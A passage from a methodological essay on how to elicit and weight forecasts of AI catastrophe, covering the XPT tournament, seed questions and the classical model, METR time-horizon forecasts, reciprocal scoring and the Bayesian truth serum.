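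The missing correlation does not show that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, partly because 38 questions measure skill poorly. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), which simulated forecasting contests, concludes that even 100 questions are too few to show differences in long-term accuracy reliably. In a simple example, every event has a 50% chance of happening, and one forecaster's estimates are off by 10 percentage points and another's by 20, each in a random direction. The better forecaster gets the better Brier score only about 80% of the time over 38 independent questions, and about 91% of the time over 100. The XPT questions also shared subjects. If they carried only as much information as 20 independent questions, roughly the proportion Calleo estimated for the study of political violence, the figure would be 73%.

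Noise in participants' scores makes real correlations look weaker. If only 30% of the variation in scores came from skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and estimates of catastrophe would show up as about 0.16 (0.3 × √0.3). With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction. The XPT result is therefore good evidence against a very strong relationship but weak evidence against a moderate one.

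A larger tournament would reduce the noise, but a correlation between accuracy and estimates of catastrophe would still show only whether skilled forecasters hold different views from unskilled ones, not whose views are right. If the most accurate quarter of participants had all put extinction at 0.1%, they might have shared an insight or a bias. Testing whether skill on near-term questions carries over to catastrophe would require scoring the same people on both.

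The next XPT questions resolve in 2030, when forecasts made eight years ahead can be compared with those made two or three years ahead. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put this at 1% and domain experts at 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Either way, the question is about what AI can do, and people who agree on that can still disagree about the danger.

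### Choosing the seeds

An organiser can determine the direction of the correction by choosing the seed questions. Suppose a strict cut-off applies to the six-person panel. Seed questions about AI benchmarks, on which worried specialists might well do best, could leave only the two safety researchers, with a pooled estimate of 15%. Seed questions about rare events and slow-moving statistics could leave only the two generalists, with a pooled estimate of 0.3%. The two estimates differ by a factor of fifty, although nobody on the panel has changed their answer.

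Mixing the two kinds of seed produces an estimate between those that each kind would give alone, and where it falls depends on the mixture. If each pair's weight were proportional to its share of the seeds, an even split would give 7.7%, and a set with one AI question in five would give 3.2%. Organisers face the same difficulty when they choose population shares for reweighting, but it is less visible here because the weights appear to reflect only the experts' accuracy.

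A forecast of AI catastrophe combines a forecast of how capable AI will become with a forecast of how people and institutions will cope with it. Benchmark questions test only the first, so Cooke's advice to take seed questions from the experts' own field doesn't settle whether they can set the weights for catastrophe. The LEAP experts' median estimates of catastrophe are 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Learning exactly how fast AI will progress would therefore change the estimate of anyone who accepts those figures by a factor of five at most, while the highest estimate on the six-person panel is a hundred times the lowest. Most of that disagreement must be about what very capable AI would do, and a superforecaster who was badly wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad could still be right about that.

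*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nevertheless proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with more weight given to the forecasters who do best. It cites a large tournament from 2011 to 2015, sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, in which tracking accuracy identified forecasters who were much better than the rest. It also describes extending such methods to long-horizon questions as an open problem. The tournaments would at least improve forecasts of AI progress, which governments need anyway.

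Asking many milestone questions would add less than it seems to, because all the answers depend on how fast AI advances. Calleo derives a limit for the classical model's accuracy score. If every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 after allowing for what the expert knows, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about seven.

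### LEAP's forecast of METR's time horizon

In a more recent milestone question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel how long the longest 80% time horizon of any AI system would be at the end of 2026. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of software task that it completes successfully 80% of the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. By the time it closed on 11 May, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

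On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, whose 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes already exceeded the public's forecast for December. METR updated its measurements in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems could then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with task length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure presumably refers to METR's more widely quoted 50% horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. If the 80% horizon grew equally fast after May, it passed the superforecasters' median within three weeks and will be near 14 hours at the end of December, about four times what either group expected. Even an 80% horizon of 4 hours, a tenth of a 40-hour week, would exceed all three medians.

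People closer to the measurements did little better. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast made on 14 January for the 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The best measured system then managed about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 by December. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra, who had since joined METR, considered the forecast much too conservative. The working week that Faisal reported in November, with six weeks of the year remaining, is roughly Cotra's 80th percentile for the end of the year.

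Using the LEAP forecast as a seed question would hardly have changed either group's weight, because the experts' and superforecasters' medians were almost identical. Both medians were too low, and reweighting the groups can't remove an error they share. An organiser could instead raise everyone's forecasts of AI progress. The misses of 2022 and 2026 both support doing so, but a correction for the speed of AI progress wouldn't automatically apply to estimates of its danger.

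Such questions can still show which individuals forecast more accurately. On a hard programming benchmark, for example, the quarter of superforecasters with the highest forecasts expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030, well above the median forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* announces a plan to identify the people who are most accurate on such questions and examine their beliefs about other topics. That would repeat the XPT comparison with many more questions and with people who had seen recent AI systems.

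The answers to the seeds can be uncertain too. Cotra reports that the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test contained few very long tasks and the best systems could do nearly all of it. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty was almost flat for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An expert's score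 on such a seed would depend partly on which statistical model the organiser preferred.

### How many rare events a test would need

The alternative is to test forecasters on rare events directly. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of events a 3% chance and another gives each 0.4%, close to the medians of the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters respectively. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5, and each that doesn't happen multiplies the odds in favour of the second by 99.6 ÷ 97, or about 1.027. It therefore takes about 76 non-events to cancel out one event.

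The number of events needed for odds of 20 to 1 depends on who is right. If 3% is correct, the average gain per event, in natural logarithms, is:

0.03 × ln(0.03 ÷ 0.004) + 0.97 × ln(0.97 ÷ 0.996) = 0.0348

The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so the organiser needs about 3.00 ÷ 0.0348 = 86 events. If 0.4% is correct, the average gain is 0.0183 per event, and the organiser needs about 164. These are averages, so an unlucky run would take longer. The table repeats the calculation for pairs of estimates from the six-person panel.

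| Estimates compared | Events needed if the higher is right | Events needed if the lower is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.2% | 4 | 14 |
| 5% and 0.4% | 37 | 81 |
| 20% and 10% | 67 | 82 |
| 0.4% and 0.2% | about 3,900 | about 4,900 |

A dozen comparable events would make it easy to tell the panel's two extreme members apart, provided the events were independent and each had the same real probability as the catastrophe in question. Nobody has a record of 14 technologies that might have ended humanity, let alone 164. Survivors can also only examine a history in which no technology ended humanity.

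An organiser could use smaller rare events instead, such as coups, reactor accidents or sudden bank failures, and collect 164 of them fairly quickly. This would show whether somebody is careful with small probabilities in general, but not whether they are right about AI, because a person can be realistic about coups and far too relaxed, or too alarmed, about AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call short-term proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*.

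*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes a 2013 remark by Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock that nobody had worked out how to run a forecasting tournament for probabilities between 0.00000001% and 1%, and that nobody would live long enough to finish one. The arithmetic above suggests that they were too pessimistic about the top of that range, at least for ordinary events that come in large numbers, but they seem to be right about extinction.

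### Ice sheets

Climate scientists have already used seed questions to weight experts' forecasts of distant outcomes. In a study published in 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues estimated how much melting ice sheets will add to sea levels by 2100, using the classical model to weight their experts. Seed questions are better suited to forecasting ice loss than AI catastrophe.

Seed questions are better suited to weighting experts on ice loss than on extinction, mainly because the seeds and the target can be the same kind of quantity. Scientists already measure how much ice Greenland and Antarctica lose, and an expert's forecast for 2100 concerns the same ice and the same physics. Calleo notes that organisers usually take seeds from the same measurement campaign as the target questions because this makes them relevant. Each decade of measurements will also rule out some of the projected paths,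 so the forecasts can be partly checked long before 2100. Extinction forecasts have no comparable seeds or checks, and a world in which AI will destroy humanity in 2060 could look the same in 2040 as one in which it never will.

The ice-sheet study shows that scientists accept this use of seed questions, but not that it works, because nobody has yet scored a forecast of sea level in 2100. If an ice sheet collapsed through a process that has barely begun, the experts who best understood recent melting might not be the best guides to the collapse. Forecasts of losing control of AI depend entirely on a process of that kind.

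### What recent elicitations of AI risk did

*Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests panels made up of AI systems, describes performance weighting as standard in high-stakes fields. Recent studies that elicit AI risk estimates from human experts have mostly not used it. In Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, the research group SaferAI asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal gang would be to build and deploy working malware with an AI system's help. The organisers told them that the chance without AI was 25%, then showed them five hacking-contest tasks of increasing difficulty and asked them to assume that each in turn was the hardest the AI could solve. Seven experts completed the workshop. The organisers set no seed questions and used a simple mean, but they excluded two experts who had misread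 the question.

The experts discussed their answers in two groups, and the groups' estimates diverged. On the fourth task, the final estimates were 55% to 60% in one group and 33% in the other. The first group thought that such contest skills would greatly help gangs with little technical ability, and the second thought that real malware development was much messier than a contest. Employers probably don't explain the gap, because the organisers put colleagues in different groups and mixed public and private organisations in each. Some of the gap existed before the discussion, but one member of the first group moved from 40% to 55% after hearing the others. With so few people this is only suggestive, but gaps between groups of experts can come from their discussions as well as their careers.

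SaferAI's fuller method, in Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, breaks an attack into steps and has experts estimate each one. Superforecasters question the experts' reasoning during the discussion. The experts also do simple calibration exercises, but only as training, and the method weights every expert equally when it combines their answers. The organisers tried one quality check close to a seed question. They gave a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that this one expert was careful, but the check did not test whether the expert could produce accurate estimates, which is harder than noticing wrong ones.

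*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists who left most of these issues unsettled. Participants thought good generalist forecasters could match specialists on some estimates, but it remains an open question whether superforecasters can usefully judge how much an AI system would help with one step of a cyberattack. The paper also recommends combining several risk models, as weather forecasters do when they weight models by predictive skill. Weather forecasters can set those weights because they learn every morning how each model did, but the paper acknowledges that the usual tools for validating models need data that does not exist for catastrophic AI risks.

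Seeds could still work for some of the steps. Murray and Papadatos's team recommend "uplift studies", experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. If researchers ran one on malware, organisers could score the experts' earlier estimates for that step and use the scores to weight the same experts' estimates for similar, untested steps. The seeds would then resemble the targets about as closely as they do in the studies that support Cooke's method. SaferAI has tried its approach mainly on cyberattacks, where it starts from the risk without AI and estimates how much AI adds. Loss of control has no such baseline, because the risk does not exist without AI.

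## Reciprocal scoring: paying people to predict each other's forecasts

When no seed question resembles the one an organiser cares about, the organiser can still use reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster earns a prize for predicting what another group of forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues designed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that nobody will ever settle, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it.

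The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two teams that have no contact. Everyone answers the same question, and each person's prize shrinks with the squared distance between their answer and the other team's median. If that median is 4%, an answer of 7% is three times as far away as an answer of 5%, so its squared distance is nine times as large. Forecasters learn their scores within days, even on a question about the year 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommended the method for extinction risks partly for this reason, though they called such scores a "silver standard" and preferred scores based on real outcomes.

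### Anna, Bob and Charlie

People paid to agree with one another may not tell the truth. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick, so their own taste hardly matters. Karger and colleagues argue that paying forecasters to match each other's forecasts can still reward honest work, as long as each expects the others to work honestly. Honest effort would then be an equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing only their own answer.

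In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three answers match and nothing if they don't. Nobody gains by switching once all three agree, so agreeing on 0 is an equilibrium, just as agreeing on 100 million or 500 million is. The organiser can't tell a lazy equilibrium from a careful one because they don't know the answer.

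Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always works hard, that Bob and Charlie know somebody in the group does, and that everyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same answer. Bob can then match Anna only by doing the modelling himself, so 500 million becomes the only equilibrium.

Careful research probably doesn't lead everyone to the same answer about AI. The XPT's participants had four months and financial incentives to share their best arguments, but neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). If careful research could lead Anna to 20% or to 0.2%, Bob can't match her forecast just by being careful. They could match more easily by both reporting a well-known published figure, such as the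 5% median from the AI Impacts survey.

Other failures are easier to prevent. Organisers can discourage laziness by choosing forecasters who value their reputations, requiring visible contributions to team discussions, and having outside judges rate the written reasoning. They can make it hard for friends on different teams to agree on an answer by keeping team members anonymous and using more than two teams.

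Private information is a harder problem. If a forecaster has read an untranslated article that changes her estimate, but doubts that the other team has seen it, the prize gives her a reason to ignore it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) that they all miss it. But outsiders almost never learn what an engineer knows after watching an unreleased AI model fail a safety test. If each had a 0.1% chance of learning it, all 50 would miss it 95% of the time, and the engineer would probably win more by forecasting as if the test had never happened.

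### What the prize does to an honest answer

Karger and colleagues also set out a general model, in which forecasters care about both the truth and the prize. A forecaster loses α times the squared distance between their report and the truth, and π times the squared distance between their report and the average of everyone else's reports. Here α is how much the forecaster cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize. (Their experiments use the median instead of the average, so that a few outliers can't move the target.) The report with the smallest expected loss is:

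best report = (α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others) ÷ (α + π)

The paper's printed formula leaves out the division by α + π, without which the two weights need not add up to 1.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of a catastrophe is 10% and expects the others to average 4%. If the prize and the truth count equally (α = π), the best report is 7%. If the prize counts four times as much as the truth, the best report is (10% + 4 × 4%) ÷ 5 = 5.2%. As the prize grows, the best report approaches 4%, which doesn't reflect the forecaster's own opinion at all.

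This doesn't happen in the model because Karger and colleagues assume that each forecaster receives an independent signal centred on the truth and has no other information. Someone whose signal is 10% takes 10% as the best guess of the truth. Because everyone else's signals are centred on the truth too, 10% is also the best guess of the others' average. The two parts of the formula are then equal, so the weights make no difference and the forecaster reports 10%. A larger prize leads forecasters to put in more effort, which makes their signals more precise, and they still report honestly.

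People asked about AI danger already know that others see it differently. A safety researcher, for example, can guess that a superforecaster will give a lower figure. Karger and colleagues accept that forecasters who expect their peers to be biased may misreport, but they answer that assuming bias is a losing strategy when everyone in the tournament has a strong record. Superforecasters' estimates have been well calibrated on a broad range of questions, as they point out, but nobody has that kind of record on human extinction.

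### Shared offsets and minority offsets

If everyone shares an offset, reciprocal scoring reproduces it. With a true probability of 2% and an offset of +1 in log-odds, both teams' medians will be close to 5.3%, more than twice the true value, and everyone will still receive a good prize.

A survey of the public for the XPT gives an idea of how large a shared offset could be. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in a million, put it six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave percentages. An institute employee replied that the tournament's participants were probably less sensitive to the wording. But if the wording did shift all their forecasts in the same direction, it would have shifted their predictions of one another too, and their scores would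 not have shown it.

If only one group has an offset, the prize encourages that group to hide it. The invented six-person panel shows how far this can go. Suppose each team has one safety researcher, one engineer and one generalist, everyone knows what the others believe, and the prize counts four times as much as the truth. If people also anticipate that the others will adjust their answers, the reports settle at these values:

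| Panel member | Team | Believes | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | A | 20% | 6.7% |
| Engineer | A | 5% | 3.7% |
| Generalist | A | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Safety researcher | B | 10% | 4.9% |
| Engineer | B | 2% | 3.3% |
| Generalist | B | 0.2% | 3.0% |

The highest belief is a hundred times the lowest, but the highest report is only 2.4 times the lowest. An official who saw only the reports would conclude that the panel largely agrees, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

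The two engineers set the target because their forecasts are in the middle of their teams, and any other group in that position would set it instead. If each team had one safety researcher at 20% and two generalists at 0.4% and 0.2%, the median report would be 0.4% and the safety researcher would report 4.3%. If each had two safety researchers at 20% and 10% and one generalist at 0.4%, the median would be 10% and the generalist would report 8.1%. The organiser's choice of whom to invite therefore determines which group's offset prevails, just as population shares do in reweighting. Hiding the minority's offset does no harm when the minority is the biased group, but a simple median of honest answers would also have ignored that minority.

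### Ten questions in June 2021

Karger and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,284 online participants to test whether the prize leads people to forecast well. In early June 2021, they forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the price of oil, new COVID-19 cases in India, the maximum temperature in New York and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, participants gave five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

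The organisers randomly assigned the participants to three groups. They told one group that the five people closest to the real outcomes, measured by Brier score, would win $100 each. They told another that the prizes would go to the five people closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The control group knew that five winners would be drawn by lot. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions and competed for an accuracy prize.

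The scores below measure error, so lower is better. Karger and colleagues scaled them so that the control group's average was 0 and its standard deviation was 1. The control group's median is below 0 because a few very poor forecasters raised its average.

| Group | Median error, best guesses | Median error, all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
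| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On best guesses, reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring, and both clearly beat the control group. On the full set of percentiles, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse, with about two-thirds of Brier scoring's improvement over the control group. The percentile result is more relevant to catastrophes, because their probability depends on the tails of a distribution.

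The prize seems to have worked by making people try harder. The median participant spent 44 minutes on the survey under reciprocal scoring, compared with 37 in the control group. Participants showed little sign of having learned to predict the superforecasters. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the reciprocal group's median forecast was about 122,000, the control group's was 117,000 and the superforecasters' was 75,000. On five of the ten questions, the reciprocal group came no closer to the superforecasters' median than the control group did. Most participants were probably giving their own best guess, as the model predicts for people who have no idea how others' views differ from theirs.

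The experiment shows that people will work for this kind of prize when the target is a panel known to be accurate. It could not show what happens when the panel is wrong, because the superforecasters were the most accurate group. The participants also had little positional bias to hide or correct, because nobody's career depended on the number of earthquakes.

### Thirteen policies against COVID-19

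Karger and colleagues then used reciprocal scoring on questions without answers. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records spent two weeks estimating how many Americans COVID-19 would kill that year and the next. They also estimated the 2020 toll if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies, two of which combined several measures. The difference between the 2020 toll with and without a policy was their estimate of the lives that policy would save. The teams had no contact with each other, and each member's prize depended on the squared distance from the other team's median.

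The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Both expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a strict three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 by their pooled estimate. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It generally found weaker effects for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy, but most real orders were looser than the one in the question.

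Two independent teams of excellent forecasters agreed closely on total deaths, but both expected a much milder epidemic than the one that occurred. The median forecast was about 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021. The real toll for 2020 was just under 379,000, and another 317,000 people had died by 29 September 2021, almost three times the forecast for the whole year. Because the teams agreed, scoring each against the other's median could not have revealed the error in advance. An error this large doesn't prove bias, since forecasters with good judgment are sometimes unlucky, and a ranking of policies can be right even if the totals are wrong.

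Karger and colleagues also asked the forecasters, anonymously, whether they had reported what they believed. Twelve of the 19 who answered said they always had. The other seven said they had sometimes reported a forecast that differed from their real belief, typically by about 15%. This distortion is small, but these forecasters had similar backgrounds and little reason to expect the other team to disagree with them. On a panel of safety researchers and generalists, a person's belief would be much further from the likely median, and they would gain far more by moving their forecast towards it.

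### The best predictors in the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute used a modified form of reciprocal scoring in the XPT for every forecast about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast, then separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The score depended on these predictions, so it measured intersubjective accuracy, which is skill at predicting other people's forecasts. Nobody had to misstate their own belief to win, but participants also had no direct incentive to be honest or careful about their own figure for 2100.

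People with higher intersubjective accuracy, meaning they better predicted others' forecasts, gave lower risk estimates for every catastrophe in the tournament. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compared all participants with the top fifth of each group on this measure.

| Group | Extinction from AI by 2100, everyone | Extinction, best predictors | AI catastrophe by 2100, everyone | Catastrophe, best predictors |
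|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% | 12% | 3% |

These figures are all medians, and a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Counting only the best predictors among the AI experts would cut the experts' estimate of extinction by a factor of 12, to below the typical superforecaster's.

The figures come from very few people, with five best predictors among the AI experts and 16 among the superforecasters. With only five experts, each of their medians is one person's answer. Superforecasters as a whole scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may know one another's habits, since they are a small community that has spent years discussing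 forecasts together.

The Unjournal, which publishes independent evaluations of research, released two reviews of the XPT report in 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2*. A journal published a shorter version the following year, and The Unjournal used an AI model, Claude 4.5, to compare the two versions with the evaluators' suggestions. According to this comparison, the published paper did not include several major suggestions, including more statistical inference. The Unjournal added that the evaluators or the AI could be mistaken, or that the changes may not have been justified. More inference would be useful here, because a table of medians doesn't show how easily chance could produce differences between groups of 5 and 16 people.

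### Predicting people and predicting events

The lower estimates deserve more trust only if people who predict others well also predict events well. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 measures that researchers have used to identify skilled forecasters. It ranks measures based on real outcomes first and intersubjective measures second, ahead of behaviour on the forecasting site, psychological tests and credentials. Most of the evidence on intersubjective measures concerns people whose own forecasts were close to the crowd's, which is a slightly different skill from predicting the crowd. The review could not test reciprocal scoring on its main data, because that tournament had not asked forecasters to predict one another.

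Helmer, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, had people make a forecast and then predict the answers of an average forecaster and of a superforecaster. People who predicted these answers well also tended to forecast well. In a study of 894 participants reported in *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, intersubjective measures identified skilled forecasters more efficiently than scores based on outcomes did.

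Comparing forecasters with a crowd can work better than comparing them with actual outcomes, because outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, one forecaster says 35% and another says 60%. If the event happens, the second forecaster gets the better Brier score, so the worse forecaster wins 30% of the time. If the crowd's pooled forecast is 32%, a comparison with the crowd favours the better forecaster every time. This also saves a lot of waiting, because it normally takes about 100 resolved questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, according to *the forecasting proficiency test*, an essay by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that first identified superforecasters.

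The advantage disappears when the crowd is biased. If the crowd's forecast in the same example were 60%, the comparison would favour the worse forecaster on every such question. Asking more questions would average out the luck in the outcomes but not the crowd's bias. Atanasov and Himmelstein say that scores based on distance from the crowd assume an unbiased crowd.

That assumption failed on the only AI forecasts in the XPT that can be checked so far. Someone who in 2022 gave AI a 60% chance of gold-medal performance at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad would have been far from every consensus but more accurate than almost everyone. Reciprocal scoring would have given them a poor score for the three years before the result was known.

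Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend trusting intersubjective scores only where they prove useful, for example by reducing random variation between forecasts or by predicting real outcomes. To test this, they propose attaching a question about other people's forecasts to each question about a distant event. The XPT has done this, so researchers can use its short-term questions to test whether the people who best predicted others' forecasts were also better at predicting events. The proposal can't directly check estimates of catastrophe, because only earlier outcomes are available for comparison.

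### Why the most worried people overestimated others' worry

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run. Their long-range forecasts were also unusually extreme, but their short-range ones were not. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues think that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of embarrassment, as with a forecast for 2100 but not one for next year. If so, the worried participants' high estimates are partly motivated reasoning, and an organiser would have grounds to discount them.

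The same pattern could appear without motivated reasoning. In Karger and colleagues' model, an honest forecaster expects the average of the others' estimates to match their own. Anyone far above the median will therefore overestimate the others' worry, and anyone far below it will underestimate it. Suppose everyone on the six-person panel predicts that the group's median is halfway, in log-odds, between their own estimate and the real median of 3.5%. The safety researcher at 20% predicts 8.7%, the engineer at 5% predicts 4.2%, and the generalist at 0.2% predicts 0.85%. The engineer predicts best because the engineer's estimate is closest to the median, regardless of who is right about AI.

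The choice of scale also affects who scores better. In log-odds, the generalist's prediction is further from 3.5% than the safety researcher's. In percentage points, the generalist is 2.7 points too low and the safety researcher 5.2 points too high, so the safety researcher's squared error is almost four times as large. If the XPT scored predictions in percentage points, people with low estimates had an advantage on every question about a rare event, which could account for some of the link between high scores and low estimates.

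People also learn what others think from the people around them. According to the XPT report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, and worry about AI is common in it. Someone who spends time mainly with worried people has good evidence that others are worried, but from an unusual sample. The experts may have become a more unusual group during the tournament, since 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to a commenter on the institute's announcement.

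The worried participants may also have known something the majority didn't. The AI experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, which fits this reading, although the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of catastrophe. But knowledge of AI doesn't by itself explain why people misjudged their colleagues. Somebody who knows more should expect others to give different answers. They would overestimate others' worry only if they believed everyone already knew the same facts, or that anyone who looked at the evidence would be convinced.

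Motivated reasoning, keeping unusual company and having private knowledge would all lead worried people to overestimate others' worry, so the overestimate doesn't show which explanation is right. Another XPT result is slightly more informative. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Special knowledge of AI would give them no reason to be more pessimistic about nuclear war. A general tendency to give high or low probabilities explains this better, but it applies to the sceptics as much as to the worried, so it doesn't show which group is closer to the truth.

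An organiser could learn more from people who predict their opponents accurately and still disagree with them. Karger and colleagues mention a variant, by Scoblic and others, in which forecasters predict what each of four schools of thought about China would say. For AI, everyone could predict the answers of the safety researchers, the company engineers and the generalists separately. A safety researcher who predicts the generalists' answers almost exactly, and still says 20%, has probably understood the case against that figure and rejected it. The same is true of a generalist who predicts the safety researchers well and still says 0.2%. If both do well, the organiser will know that they don't disagree because they are ignorant of each other's views, but will have no way to choose between the two figures.

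## Other scores that need no known answer

Reciprocal scoring uses people's predictions of one another to decide what to pay them. Other methods use such predictions, or the pattern of agreement between people, to choose an answer, weight the respondents or close a question whose answer nobody can check. Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 such schemes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and concluded that there is still too little evidence to recommend any of them for policy.

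Like reciprocal scoring, these scores let the organiser pay people straight away, which helps with questions about disaster. Lehmann describes a manager who asks staff how likely the firm is to go bankrupt and promises a bonus for accuracy next quarter. Since nobody will collect a bonus from a bankrupt firm, the staff do best by answering zero. An accuracy prize for forecasting extinction would give forecasters the same incentive.

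### Answers more common than people expect

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the "Bayesian truth serum", which asks each respondent two questions. They choose an answer from a list, and they predict what share of the other respondents will choose each answer. The main part of a respondent's score depends on whether their answer is more common than people predicted:

information score = ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ average predicted share)

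The average prediction is a geometric mean. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), half the respondents give an answer that people expected from only a quarter, so that answer scores ln 2, or 0.69. If people had expected it from three-quarters, it would score −0.41. Respondents also lose points for inaccurate predictions. When the answer and prediction scores count equally, all respondents' scores add up to zero, so they are competing for a fixed sum.

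In 2017 Prelec and two colleagues turned this idea into a way of choosing an answer, the "surprisingly popular" rule. The organiser picks the answer that a larger share of respondents chose than respondents predicted on average, even if most of them rejected it.

Suppose we ask 100 people whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, which is actually Canberra. Everyone knows that Sydney is famous, so they expect 90% of people to say yes if it is the capital and 60% if it is not. Before thinking about it, everyone gives Sydney a 70% chance of being the capital. People whose memory points to yes become more confident and, by Bayes' rule, predict that 83% will say yes. By the same rule, those who remember something about Canberra predict 71%.

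| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 78% | −0.26 |
| No | 40% | 22% | +0.65 |

"No" is surprisingly popular, so the rule picks it over a 60 to 40 majority for "yes". The rule works because nobody is certain whether Sydney is the capital, so every prediction of the share answering yes falls between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60% if Sydney is not the capital, which is below every prediction, and 90% if it is, which is above every prediction. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) gives the general version, with two possible states of the world and two possible signals.

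An informed minority can therefore win, but only if its answer is more common when it is true than when it is false, and if respondents roughly agree on how common it would be in each case. The minority doesn't need to be large or confident.

This is promising for positional bias. Sydney's fame biases people towards yes, and the rule removes that bias because everybody knows about it and allows for it in their predictions. The rule would also remove safety researchers' offset if everyone knew how many of them would be alarmed even if AI were safe. But nobody knows this, and people who disagree about AI danger also disagree about how much of the alarm is a response to evidence.

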